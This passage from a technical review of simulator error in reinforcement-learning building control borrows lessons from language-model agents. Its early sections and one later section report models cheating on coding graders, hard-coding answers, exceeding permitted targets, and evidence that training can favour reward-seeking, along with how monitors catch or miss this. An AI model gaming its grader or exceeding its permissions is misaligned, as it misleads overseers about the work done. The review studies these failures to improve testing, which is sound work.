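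The measured rates also depend heavily on whether researchers count all attempts to cheat or only those that earned a reward. In a large group of Mythos 5.1's coding environments, Anthropic found that about 0.06 percent of training runs contained cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier Claude models. Attempts were far more common. Each model attempted to cheat in roughly 20 to 28 percent of runs on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models.

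A measured rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But a hundred runs without a violation would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and conditions outside the test may differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

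### Wrong dynamics and wrong scores

Errors in dynamics and errors in scoring both inflate a policy's training score, but they behave differently once the policy leaves training. Let $J(P,r)$ be the total reward a policy collects when $P$ determines what happens after each action and $r$ determines the reward. Training uses a simulator $\hat P$ and a scoring rule $\hat r$. The real system is $P$, and $r$ is a score that would capture what the owner actually wants. The total error in the training score is then

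$$J(\hat P,\hat r)-J(P,r)=\big[J(\hat P,\hat r)-J(P,\hat r)\big]+\big[J(P,\hat r)-J(P,r)\big]$$

The first bracket is the dynamics error, which engineers can measure by running the policy in the real system and calculating the same score from real measurements. If a policy scores 90 in the simulator and 60 in the building, the dynamics error is 30 points. If the owner would rate the real result at only 50, the scoring rule adds another 10 points of error, which thermometers and electricity meters can't detect.

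Feldt's brakes would have lost their perfect score the first time someone measured the force on a real cable. The policy that turned down its fan because LightGBM predicted a cool room lost its advantage when the test building overheated. But rerunning o3's graphics program with the same grader would produce the same high grade, because the files and processes it manipulated were real. To find the exploit, someone has to check whether the program does the calculation.

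Most documented cases among language-model agents are scoring errors, whereas the building cases in earlier sections are mostly errors in dynamics. Exceptions among the building cases include the energy bonus that Ali and colleagues rejected for their hotel controller and the FLEXLAB reward that let the agent draw more power at peak times.

### When the model describes the flaw

A building controller can exploit a thermal model without representing that model. The fan policy needed only to set low fan speeds at certain temperatures and times of day, and it did not have to distinguish a simulated room from a real one.

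A language model may describe what it is doing, which makes some exploits much easier to find. In a comment in its graphics program, o3 labelled the line that returned the stored answer a "shortcut path". METR asked it ten times whether such a plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Zhong and colleagues used other language models as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger projects.

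A model's written statements do not prove what it believes. Anthropic first attributed several security incidents to its models believing they were in a simulation, because the models had written that they were. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that it should not have relied on those statements alone. METR adds that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggests correcting the scoring program instead.

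*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that checking programs against tests the agents had never seen added very little to what a language-model judge already caught. That result is not a reason to skip testing a building controller in a second simulator. The controller writes no explanation or code for a judge to read, so engineers have to look for exploits in its actions and their physical effects. A second simulator may be the only way to expose the calibration error before the controller reaches the building.

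### What building engineers can use

The most useful lesson for buildings is to test a simulator with an optimiser at least as strong as the one that will train in it. Anthropic searched for loopholes in its desktop tasks before using them, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find some of the cheats that Mythos 5.1 later found. It also did not recheck older tasks when its testing improved. Similarly, a simulator that gives plausible results under a rule-based controller, or in a short training run, may still contain an error that longer training will exploit. Weaker models found more of the loopholes when Anthropic gave them much more computing time, so a deliberate search for bad policies can be worth the computing time it takes.

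Suspiciously good results are worth investigating, as Feldt's was, but looking only at those results misses some exploits. METR examined unusually high scores on RE-Bench and also had a language model read the runs. In one comparison, the model found two cases that the score check missed, but missed one that the score check found. A building-control policy could also combine a real saving with a false one and produce an unremarkable total. Energy use, cooling delivered and room temperature should therefore be checked separately, even when the total looks plausible.

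Engineers need to train again after fixing an error because, as the second carbon search shows, correcting one flaw can make another the most rewarding to exploit. Varying the simulator during training may reduce the reward from exploiting any single flaw, but it does not correct an error that all the versions share.

Hiding the scoring code from an agent is much less useful for building control. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from language models, the models almost never managed to cheat, although they also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Those models were not training on the tasks and had only a few attempts. A building policy never sees the simulator's code. It finds the simulator's errors through the rewards it receives over hundreds of thousands of steps, so hiding the code does not prevent it from finding them.

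The risk of a learned behavior spreading is also narrower, because a controller that can only set air temperatures and fan speeds cannot guess passwords. But if a team uses that policy as the starting point for a second building's controller, the new controller may inherit a response that was rewarded only because of an error in the first building's simulator.

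## Trials of training methods and safeguards that tolerate simulator error

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many slightly different versions of a simulator. Before each training episode, the program draws new values for simulator parameters, such as insulation and heat capacity, without giving the policy those values. The aim, according to *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is for the real system to look like one more draw from the same distribution.

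A related method, robust RL, trains for the worst case instead of the average. If $J(\pi,\rho)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\rho$, the two methods look for

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[J(\pi,\rho)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\;\min_{\rho}\;J(\pi,\rho)$$

In practice, a robust training program keeps searching for the parameters that hurt the current policy most and trains on those.

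Field evidence for these methods, and for the others below, is thin, so most of the trials here took place in simulation.

### What a wide range costs

The RC room shows how much a trained policy depends on the range of simulated parameters. The room starts at 21 °C with 0 °C outside and must stay above 18.5 °C. Its real time constant is 28 hours, so it can go about 3.5 hours without heating. Suppose the policy must fix the length of the heating pause in advance, and the penalty for an hour below the limit is four times the reward for an hour without heating. Lengthening the pause then raises the average reward as long as fewer than a quarter of the simulated rooms are already too cold, so domain randomisation lengthens it until a quarter are. Robust RL stops when the leakiest simulated room reaches the limit.

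| Time constants in training (spread evenly) | Pause under domain randomisation | Pause under robust RL |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10 to 60 hours | 2.9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 30 to 60 hours | 4.8 hours | 3.8 hours |

With the widest range, robust RL pauses for almost two thirds less time than the real room allows, because it plans for a much leakier room. Domain randomisation pauses for about a fifth less. With the last range, which leaves out the real room, both methods pause for too long. Both therefore still require knowing roughly what the building is like.

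A policy that stores earlier readings can do better than this compromise. After one hour without heating, a room with a time constant of 28 hours is at 20.3 °C and one with 40 hours is at 20.5 °C. With a good thermometer, the policy can tell the rooms apart and shorten the pause in the 28-hour room, which loses heat faster. Training in a single simulator does not reward learning to do this.

Engineers can also make the range too wide by accident. If they vary the resistance $R$ and the heat capacity $C$ independently by 30 percent either way, the time constant $RC$ runs from 0.49 to 1.69 times its original value. But temperatures from one cold night without heating would have determined $RC$ quite well, so many of the simulated rooms contradict measurements the engineers already have. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a distribution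 that can represent correlated parameters and several clusters of buildings, and that adapts during training. Its goal is one controller that transfers across many thermal zones.

The Madrid house comes closest to a field trial. Its policy trained with randomised weather and setpoints, but too much else changed during the project to isolate the effect of randomisation. The drawback of varied training is clearer in simulations by Taboga and colleagues, where the agents that switched houses every winter did much worse than the specialists.

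### Practising where the policy is unsure

Training on randomly drawn conditions can waste time on easy or absurd ones, so active RL looks for informative conditions instead. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (Jang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called ActivePLR on an EnergyPlus model of a single-storey building with five zones. The agent chose heating and cooling setpoints every hour. A vector $\phi$ of five numbers shifted the average outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine for a whole simulated year.

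1. The critic estimated the long-run reward several times for the same starting conditions, each time with a random part of its network switched off. The variance of the answers, $L$, served as the measure of uncertainty.
2. The program adjusted the weather step by step to increase $L(\phi)-\gamma\lVert\phi-\phi_0\rVert$, within fixed limits. The second term keeps the weather near the normal weather $\phi_0$, and here $\gamma$ is the weight on that term and not the discount factor.
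3. The agent trained for a year in that weather, and the program stored the weather pattern. In some later episodes it repeated stored patterns instead, preferring those where the critic's predictions had been furthest off.

The reward consisted only of penalties for energy use and discomfort. If the rule-based controller's total penalty in normal Arizona weather is 100, the percentages that Jang and colleagues report give these results:

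| Controller | Penalty in normal weather | Loss of reward with a finer time step |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100 | little or none |
| Trained in random weather | 91 | about 7% |
| Trained in normal weather only | 84 | 8.5% |
| ActivePLR | 76 | 3.1% |

Training in random weather made the agent worse, even in the extreme weather it was meant to prepare for. In five extreme weather patterns, including a hot drought and a cold snap, that agent did only about as well as the rule-based controller and worse than the agent trained in normal weather alone. Jang and colleagues suspect that the random patterns were too unrealistic to be useful. ActivePLR's advantage is also smaller than it appears in the table. Over normal and extreme weather together, it beat ordinary training by 3 percent, though it and a simpler variant cut the number of days with comfort violations by 15 percent.

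The last column is meant to represent the move to a real building, but it is a weak substitute. The team ran the same simulator with a time step of 15 minutes instead of an hour. The modelled walls and equipment, and any errors in them, stayed the same, so the result reveals little about calibration error. The method also has a deeper limit, because the critic is uncertain about conditions that were rare in its training. These agents trained for 3 million simulated hours, or about 342 years. If the simulator is wrong about a common condition, that much training will make the critic confident in a wrong estimate.

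### Models that disagree

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job, usually on the same records but with different starting weights or samples of the data. Where records are plentiful the models tend to agree, and elsewhere they drift apart. A pessimistic training method uses the drift as a warning and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures how far apart the models' predictions are for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy is. The penalty is a softer version of Kearns and Singh's rule that unfamiliar states give zero reward. If $\lambda$ is too large, the policy keeps to the old controller's actions, because the models agree about those.

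The penalty cannot detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model predicts a room temperature 3 °C too low, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the individual part to 0.45 °C but does not reduce the shared 3 °C error. The models' predictions still differ by only about a degree, so the penalty is small despite the shared error.

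In the fan experiment by Guo, Fu and colleagues, ten more LightGBM models with the same inputs and data would probably have learned the same false link between a slow fan and a cool room, and given similar predictions. The predictions of an RC model in the ensemble would have been more likely to differ, because it has different weaknesses.

Ding, Cerpa and Du (2024), in *Multi-Zone HVAC Control With Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an ensemble of neural networks in a simulated five-zone office in Fresno, California. Their system, MB2C, gives more weight to networks that have predicted more accurately, instead of relying on a penalty for disagreement between them. It then generates many random sequences of setpoints and averages them, giving more weight to those with better predicted results. This average should depend less on any one overrated sequence than simply choosing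 the sequence with the best predicted result, the approach most vulnerable to the optimizer's curse.

MB2C used 8.23 percent less energy than an earlier model-based method at similar comfort. Model-free RL needed 500,000 quarter-hour steps of data, or more than 14 years. MB2C needed about a tenth as much, which is still about 16 months of operation. Weighting networks by accuracy could also favour those whose predictions don't depend on the controller's actions, like the early chiller-plant networks of Luo and colleagues.

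### Physics built in

Physical constraints can be built into the model or the policy. Di Natale and colleagues, and Jiang and Dong, build them into the model, using networks whose structure ensures that cooling lowers the temperature even if the records suggest otherwise. This prevents responses with the wrong sign, an error that all the models in an ensemble might share. The size of the response can still be wrong, for example if the model stores far too much heat.

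Hedayat, Ziarati and Manganelli (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Framework for HVAC Optimization*, constrained the policy. Its raw output first passes through a layer that maps each action into the equipment's range. A second step limits how fast the action may change:

$$a_t=a_{t-1}+R\tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat a_t-a_{t-1}}{R}\right)$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the requested action and $R$ the largest permitted change. If $R$ is 1 °C and the policy asks for a jump of 3 °C, it gets 0.995 °C. Training also penalises actions that would lead to impossible air conditions, such as a relative humidity above 100 percent.

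In an RC simulation of a building with several zones, this controller used 34.7 percent less electricity than a rule-based one, averaged over 50 runs. The same RL method without the constraints saved 16.1 percentage points less. Both agents ran in the same simulator, so the gap shows that the constraints helped training, but not that they help a policy tolerate simulator error. The controller also broke the physical rules 98.6 percent less often, as measured by the simulator's own equations.

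Most of the saving seems to come from equipment efficiency. The simulated heating or cooling delivered per unit of electricity rose from 2.87 to 4.12, which alone would cut consumption by about 30 percent. But the team had calibrated the RC model against room temperatures from a more detailed simulation, and an average temperature error of 0.37 °C is not evidence of how accurately the model represents a chiller's efficiency. Hedayat and colleagues say that the constraints are only as good as the model, and they leave tests in real buildings to later work.

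### Learning from the building's own records

Offline RL avoids simulator calibration error by training on logged data instead, but it introduces a similar problem called extrapolation error. The critic estimates an action's value by adding the recorded reward to its estimate of the policy's rewards from the next state onwards. The policy may choose an action there that the old controller never took, so the critic has to extrapolate. Training then shifts the policy towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, and no new data are collected to correct the errors.

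Suppose the records contain 100 similar cold mornings, and the heating valve was open on 99 of them. The critic's value estimate for a closed valve then comes from a single morning. Offline methods address this by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by lowering the estimated value of rare ones, so they have the same trade-off as a pessimistic ensemble. A policy that stays very close to the old controller is safe but saves very little energy.

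Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, measured how much offline training depends on its data. They generated the training data by running controllers in simulated buildings and adding random noise to the actions, more often in some datasets than in others. The best policies used up to 12.1 percent less power than the baseline controller and cut the share of temperature violations by up to 28.5 percent. With suitable data, offline training needed as little as a tenth of the data that ordinary RL did.

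For building owners, the most useful finding is that the data had to include some poor decisions. Records from a consistently good controller were not enough, which fits the algebra of the room at constant temperature. An owner whose records all come from one steady controller may first have to run the building imperfectly on purpose. Without a simulator, the new policy also gets its first test in the building.

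### Learning after deployment

A controller can keep learning after it is installed. Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues transferred one to a second Swiss office, where it continued to learn. They reported the combined savings from the transferred policy and the later learning, so it is hard to say how much the later learning added.

Starting from nothing in an occupied building is out of the question. In the Fresno simulation, RL without a model needed 237,500 steps, almost seven years, merely to overtake the rule-based controller. Correcting a simulator can be far quicker. If the RC room cools from 21 to 18.9 °C in three hours with no heating, sun or occupants, the time constant is

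$$\tau=\frac{t}{\ln(21/18.9)}\approx 28\text{ hours}$$

and an error of 0.1 °C in the final reading shifts the answer by less than an hour and a half. One quiet evening is enough to show that a simulator with a time constant of 40 hours is wrong. Engineers can then correct it and retrain the policy offline, without any trial and error at the occupants' expense. Real evenings include cooking, neighbours and wind, so it will usually take several.

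Automatic updates can also create problems, such as the negative effect of sunshine that the Indiana controller learned. New data reflect what the current controller does, and may be as uninformative as the old records. A drifting sensor can also make the model learn a change that never happened in the building. With nightly updates, the version that passed last week's checks is no longer the one running. It seems safer to put updates through the same checks as a new policy and to keep the previous version ready.

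### Safeguards outside the policy

The methods so far are all meant to produce a better policy. A safeguard limits what the policy can do in case it is bad.

Action limits are the simplest kind of safeguard. They stop a controller from sending a dangerous water temperature or switching a compressor every minute. They don't help when each command is reasonable but the combination or timing is wrong. For example, the FLEXLAB agent that triggered heating at the peak price in August probably did so without an unusual setpoint.

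A fallback controller takes over when a measurement crosses a threshold, like the FLEXLAB rule that lowered the chilled water temperature on a hot afternoon. It works even if nobody knows why the policy failed, but the threshold has to leave enough time to recover. If a fallback turns on a 5-kilowatt heater when the RC room reaches 18.5 °C, the room needs more than seven hours to get back to 20 °C, because most of the heat only replaces losses. An earlier trigger avoids this delay but also interrupts harmless pauses and reduces the saving.

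The fallback can also interfere with learning, as happened with the planning agent of Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues. If engineers let a controller learn in the building, they should record every override and tell the controller which action the equipment carried out. Frequent overrides are a sign that the policy doesn't suit the building.

Comfort triggers miss waste completely. The policy that bought needless heat from 4 to 9 pm kept the room warm, so no temperature alarm would ever go off. Catching that takes a meter and a comparison, and the comparison is slow. Suppose daily energy use still varies by 20 percent after adjustment for weather, and the learned controller wastes 10 percent. For that difference to reach two standard errors, each controller has to run for

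$$n=2\left(\frac{2\times 20}{10}\right)^2=32\text{ days}$$

or more than two months in total. Alternating by the week rather than the day reduces the effect of heat left over from the other controller's turn, but it gives fewer independent comparisons.

A team can spread the risk of deployment by handing over control in stages, starting the policy in shadow mode, then giving it one zone on working days, and later the whole building. Hedayat and colleagues propose a similar plan, not yet carried out, that moves from tests with real control hardware to a pilot site and then several sites, with fallback strategies throughout. Shadow mode is good at exposing a missing sensor or a reading in Fahrenheit, but it cannot show how the room would respond to the new policy, because the old controller still runs the building. A one-zone trial can show this, but it may miss problems the policy causes in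 neighbouring zones, as Khabbazi and Kircher's simulation showed.

### Does varied training encourage reward-seeking?

One objection specific to domain randomisation is that varied training may favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a language model that works out what its grader rewards can do the same on any task.

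An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains how this could happen. The model being trained can solve each task with a task-specific skill or by reasoning about the reward. Practice on one task does little for the specific skills that other tasks need. If reasoning about the reward carries over between tasks, each additional task strengthens it, and with enough variety it can become the dominant strategy even if it was rare at first. The result assumes that such reasoning initially scores better on average and that it carries over at least as well as the specific skills.

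The evidence from language models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find it. This single attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the first result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or its training.

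A typical building controller can hardly be a reward-seeker, which *Physics of RL* defines as a model that habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Jang and colleagues' agent turned 20 numbers into two setpoints. It had no description of its reward, and none of its actions could alter how the program calculated it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates with a very small policy that training can neither increase nor reduce a trait if no available action displays it. Reward-seeking would be more plausible in a controller built on a language model with access to its own energy logs.

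The more general half of the prediction does carry over. The same small policy became more likely to show a trait that accompanied good actions, although the reward did not depend on it. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was at the right-hand end of every level. It could learn this from that regularity alone, without a concept of reward.

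A controller trained in a randomised building simulator can still learn to exploit an error that every version shares. Suppose a team divides 200 training seasons evenly among 20 versions of a house. A trick that exploits a flaw in one version works in only 10 seasons, while a trick that exploits a flaw common to all of them works in all 200. If the versions differ in insulation but all have a battery that charges exactly as commanded, training will discourage the controller from relying on a particular level of insulation but not from relying on the battery's perfect response. The team would also have to vary that response, including how often the battery misses the commanded rate.

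## Tests of whether a simulator is good enough

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what it is for. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) advises engineers to validate a model separately for every question it will answer, because it can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Sargent also advises them to set the accuracy they need before building the model, or very soon after starting, but concedes that how to find the minimum accuracy "has received little attention".

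Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose a function $v$ assigns a value to every state. One step of planning for a policy $\pi$ computes

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

which is the expected reward of the policy's action $A$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of the next state $S'$. A model is value equivalent to the real system, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same result as the real system for all of them. Adding policies to the set can only reduce the number of models that qualify. For a controller that always holds a room at 21 °C, simulators with very different heat capacities are interchangeable. Once the set includes a policy that switches the heating off, most of them no longer qualify.

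They show that the model that best fits the data can be wrong for the task even when another model of the same type would be exactly right. They also show that if a model gives the right result in every state for fifty policies, each running a fan at one constant speed, it does so for every policy that chooses among those speeds. The second result is a good reason to test actions one by one. But the theory concerns exact agreement, so we can't use it to determine how much error a task can tolerate.

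### Sweeping the actions

In an action sweep, engineers start the simulator from the building's measured state, step the equipment through all its settings, and compare the simulated and measured responses. They should check the error at each setting separately, because a low average can hide large errors at a few settings, as it did at low fan speeds in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

A sweep of fifty fan speeds at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours. Two devices with ten settings each have 100 combinations, which take 25 hours, and a third such device raises that to more than ten days. Fifteen minutes is also too short to show how the walls respond, so engineers need to hold a few settings for several hours. Guo and colleagues write that the field still needs proper metrics for models used in control. There is no agreed limit for the error in a sweep.

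One candidate metric is the action-response correctness that *BuilDyn* (2026) reports for models of simulated buildings. A model trained on data from a building held at 22 °C scored 76 percent, and training on data in which the heating was deliberately ramped raised the score to 96 percent. A general-purpose model trained on many conventionally controlled buildings scored 54 percent. Models trained on ordinary operating records therefore most need checking with a sweep.

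Sweeping the action inside the simulator is easy, but it can only show whether the predictions change with the action. *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (2026) describes this check on forecasting models for a house in Trondheim, Norway. Raising or lowering the planned heating setpoint by 6 °C hardly changed the predicted room temperature when the models had only a short stretch of recent data, but did change it when they had a longer stretch. It is unknown whether the predictions changed by the right amount, because the house had only run with the original setpoints.

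### Intervening in the building

To test whether a simulator predicts the right size of response, engineers must record its prediction, deliberately change something in the building, and measure the result. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) estimated the effects of heating and cooling actions using one to three days of deliberate changes. Its method fixes the direction of the response in advance, so a model without that constraint may need more data.

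Different interventions expose different simulator errors. In the RC room example, the real room loses 200 watts per degree, and it is 0 °C outside. Engineers start with the room at 21 °C, switch the heating off for three hours, and then run a 5-kilowatt heater for another three.

| | After the pause | After reheating |
|---|---|---|
| Real room | 18.9 °C | 19.5 °C |
| Simulator with heat loss 30% too low | 19.5 °C | 20.7 °C |
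| Simulator with heat loss and heat capacity both 30% too low | 18.9 °C | 20.6 °C |

Only the reheating exposes the simulator with two errors.

An intervention tests the simulator only under the conditions of the day it is run. Most owners will allow one on a mild weekend when the building is empty, so the test leaves out occupants and extreme weather.

### Training on several equally good fits

When several sets of parameters fit the same records, a team can train a policy on each set and then test every policy in every simulator. Suppose that three versions of the room fit equally well, with time constants of 28, 34 and 40 hours, and each policy learns the longest heating pause that keeps its own simulated room at 18.5 °C or above. These are the temperatures at the end of the pause:

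| Policy trained with | Tested with 28 hours | 34 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 18.5 °C | 18.9 °C | 19.2 °C |
| 34 hours | 18.0 °C | 18.5 °C | 18.9 °C |
| 40 hours | 17.5 °C | 18.1 °C | 18.5 °C |

Each policy appears to work perfectly in the simulator it was trained in. Results from the other simulators show that an unlucky choice of parameters could leave the room a degree too cold.

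Each parameter set also needs several random seeds. One of Prakash and colleagues' configurations learned good actions with one seed and failed to converge with another. Five parameter sets with three seeds each make 15 training runs. At the 10 to 20 hours per run typical of sbsim, these would take 150 to 300 hours on a single processor, or less time if run in parallel. No standard defines an acceptable spread, so the limit has to come from the task, such as the lowest temperature the occupants will accept. Like an ensemble, the test cannot detect an error that all the parameter sets share.

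### Comparing rankings

A simulator can get every score wrong and still rank the best policy first. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested how well simulated scores predicted real ones for a wheeled robot navigating a room. They scanned the room into a simulator, ran nine policies in both the simulator and the real room, and calculated the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means no linear relationship.

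The coefficient for success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies reached almost every goal in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the policies exploited the simulator. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts that were impossible for the real robot, which stopped when it touched a wall. The coefficient rose to 0.844 when sliding was switched off and the random error in the simulated robot's movements was set to zero.

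That figure is probably a little too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one that worked best for the same nine policies. Testing the chosen settings on new policies would have been fairer. Real robots don't move perfectly, so the zero error suggests that the simulated movement errors were unrealistic.

Correlation also ignores how much a wrong ranking costs. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore proposes the mean maximum rank violation:

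$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|r_i-r_j|\;\mathbf 1[\text{simulator ranks } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Here $r_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 otherwise. Suppose three controllers really save 2, 10 and 11 percent. If the simulator swaps the best two, the MMRV is 0.7 percentage points, and if it swaps the worst two, it is 5.3. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases because it uses only the order.

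Good agreement between a simulator and reality in one respect is weak evidence of good agreement in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies that follow written instructions. One simulator's ranking of the policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the instructions changed, but had zero correlation with it when lighting and other visual conditions changed. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change.

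*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that simulation predicted success better than safety. Across twelve matched comparisons, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.91, but simulated and real rates of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. A human judged the real violations and a program judged the simulated ones, which may explain part of the low correlation for violations. For a building, it therefore makes sense to check the rankings for cost and comfort separately.

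Comparing only a few policies also makes a test less reliable. A simulator that ranked policies at random would get the order right one time in six with three policies and one time in 24 with four. *H2RBench* (2026) pools its results across tasks because rankings of four policies per task were too unstable. Pooling helps, but part of the resulting correlation may only show that the simulator reproduces differences in difficulty between tasks.

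Of these tests, this one takes by far the longest on a building. The robot needed 40.5 hours for its real runs. Luo and colleagues compared just two controllers, alternating them daily for about three months at each site, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). At 32 days per controller, the figure from the earlier example of a controller that wasted 10 percent, ranking five controllers would take more than five months. There is no accepted minimum correlation for passing the test.

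### Shadow mode

Logging a policy's commands in shadow mode exposes bad inputs and shows how often the policy commands settings that the sweep didn't cover. This requires a data connection and takes a few weeks, with almost no risk to the occupants.

The log can also hide a policy's mistakes, because the old controller is still running the equipment. Suppose the policy would turn the heating off at four in the afternoon. The old controller keeps the room at 21 °C, so at seven the policy is still responding to a warm room and would still leave the heating off. The log can't show whether it would have restarted the heating in time. Shadow mode hides equipment faults too. Prakash and colleagues saw supply air miss the temperature their controller had requested and their battery miss its setpoints. They could see these failures only because their controller was operating the equipment.

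The team decides how much strange behaviour in the log is too much. A sensible rule is to investigate every command outside the range the sweep covered.

### Looking for impossible physics

Engineers should also check the highest-scoring policies against physical limits, which takes a few hours. With chilled water at 7 °C and outdoor air at 35 °C, thermodynamics limits a chiller to about 10 units of cooling per unit of electricity. If a simulated chiller exceeds that limit, the simulator is wrong, however well it fits the records.

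Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, found that the load on the tyres reached about ten times the friction limit when their controller performed a J-turn in a driving simulator. In a J-turn, a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards. The simulated car had 3.5 to 11 times the sideways acceleration of the real car but only about a tenth of its body roll, although harder cornering should make a car roll more.

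A check against the friction limit would have detected this defect without a real car, although Chandra Shekar and colleagues write that only the comparison with the real car reveals it. The comparison did help them locate the defect, probably in the suspension. The simulated turn angle was realistic, averaging 182 degrees in successful trials, compared with 179 and 171 degrees in two real trials. The simulator could therefore be good enough for planning the turn even though it was useless for predicting the forces.

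Their results also show how much the scoring rule matters. One combination of settings did best on the test program's own score, with 54 percent success, but that score counted rotation after the controller had handed back control. The same combination never succeeded under a stricter test that ended at the handover.

Physical checks miss errors that are possible but false, such as the heating missing from the FLEXLAB simulator, which broke no physical law.

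### An agent that lost to a constant setting

Even a perfect simulator is a poor test if the task is too easy. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Bo Li and Chen Zhang audited the standard agent for sbsim, Google's office simulator. The agent sets the temperatures of the supply air and of the hot water. For comparison, Li and Zhang ran a policy that ignored every sensor and always chose the lowest settings, 12 °C air and 37 °C water. On the simulated day, 6 July 2023, none of these controllers violated the comfort limits:

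| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| The building's usual schedule | $41.27 |
| Standard agent | $37.18 |
| Agent trained without the schedule's data | $35.57 |
| Lowest settings all day | $35.51 |

The standard agent saved 9.9 percent compared with the schedule, but the constant setting saved 14 percent. At most, this result shows that the agent learned to turn the settings down. A scenario that a constant action solves cannot show whether an agent has learned to control a building, because the agent never needs to respond to weather, occupants or the time of day.

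Most of the agent's shortfall against the constant policy came from the standard setup, which starts training with 1,440 steps of the schedule already in the agent's memory. The schedule heats the water to 77 °C during working hours. Starting with an empty memory removed 96 percent of the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since eight versions of the agent with the pre-filled memory all finished within 24 cents of each other.

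The audit also found that the training software multiplied the agent's discount factor of 0.99 by the simulator's factor of 0.9, giving 0.891. With five-minute steps, that cut the planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes, too short to plan preheating for the next morning. Correcting the discount factor barely changed the cost, which came to $37.41. This doesn't show that the short horizon is harmless, because choosing the same setting all day requires no planning. When Li and Zhang gave comfort more weight, the agent with the corrected horizon did preheat, and the cost rose to $38.49.

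The audit covers one mild day, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C, and Li and Zhang expect the lowest settings to be inadequate in cold weather. They also assume that the lowest settings are the cheapest, without testing every combination. However, the agent that started with an empty memory came within six cents of the cost of the lowest settings.

In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond July. They averaged a trained agent's actions over whole weeks and ran the resulting constant settings in the same simulator. These settings still beat the schedule in two-week tests starting in August, September, October and November. The settings came from the agent's actions during the same test periods, so the comparison benefits somewhat from hindsight. Goldfeder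 and colleagues still conclude that the schedule is inefficient and that better simple schedules should be possible.

Running a few constant policies takes minutes. If one of them beats the agent, the team needs a harder scenario, such as a cold day with high evening energy prices, to learn anything about the agent or the simulator.

### From tests to a decision

Cheap tests should come first, because they may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

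1. Write down the task, the season, the permitted actions and the largest acceptable error in comfort and cost.
2. Score constant settings and a simple rule in the simulator. If a constant setting wins, choose a harder scenario.
3. Sweep the actions in the simulator, and check the best policies for impossible physics.
4. Intervene in the building, and discard parameter sets whose predictions miss by more than the task allows.
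5. Train on the remaining sets with several seeds, and test every policy in every simulator.
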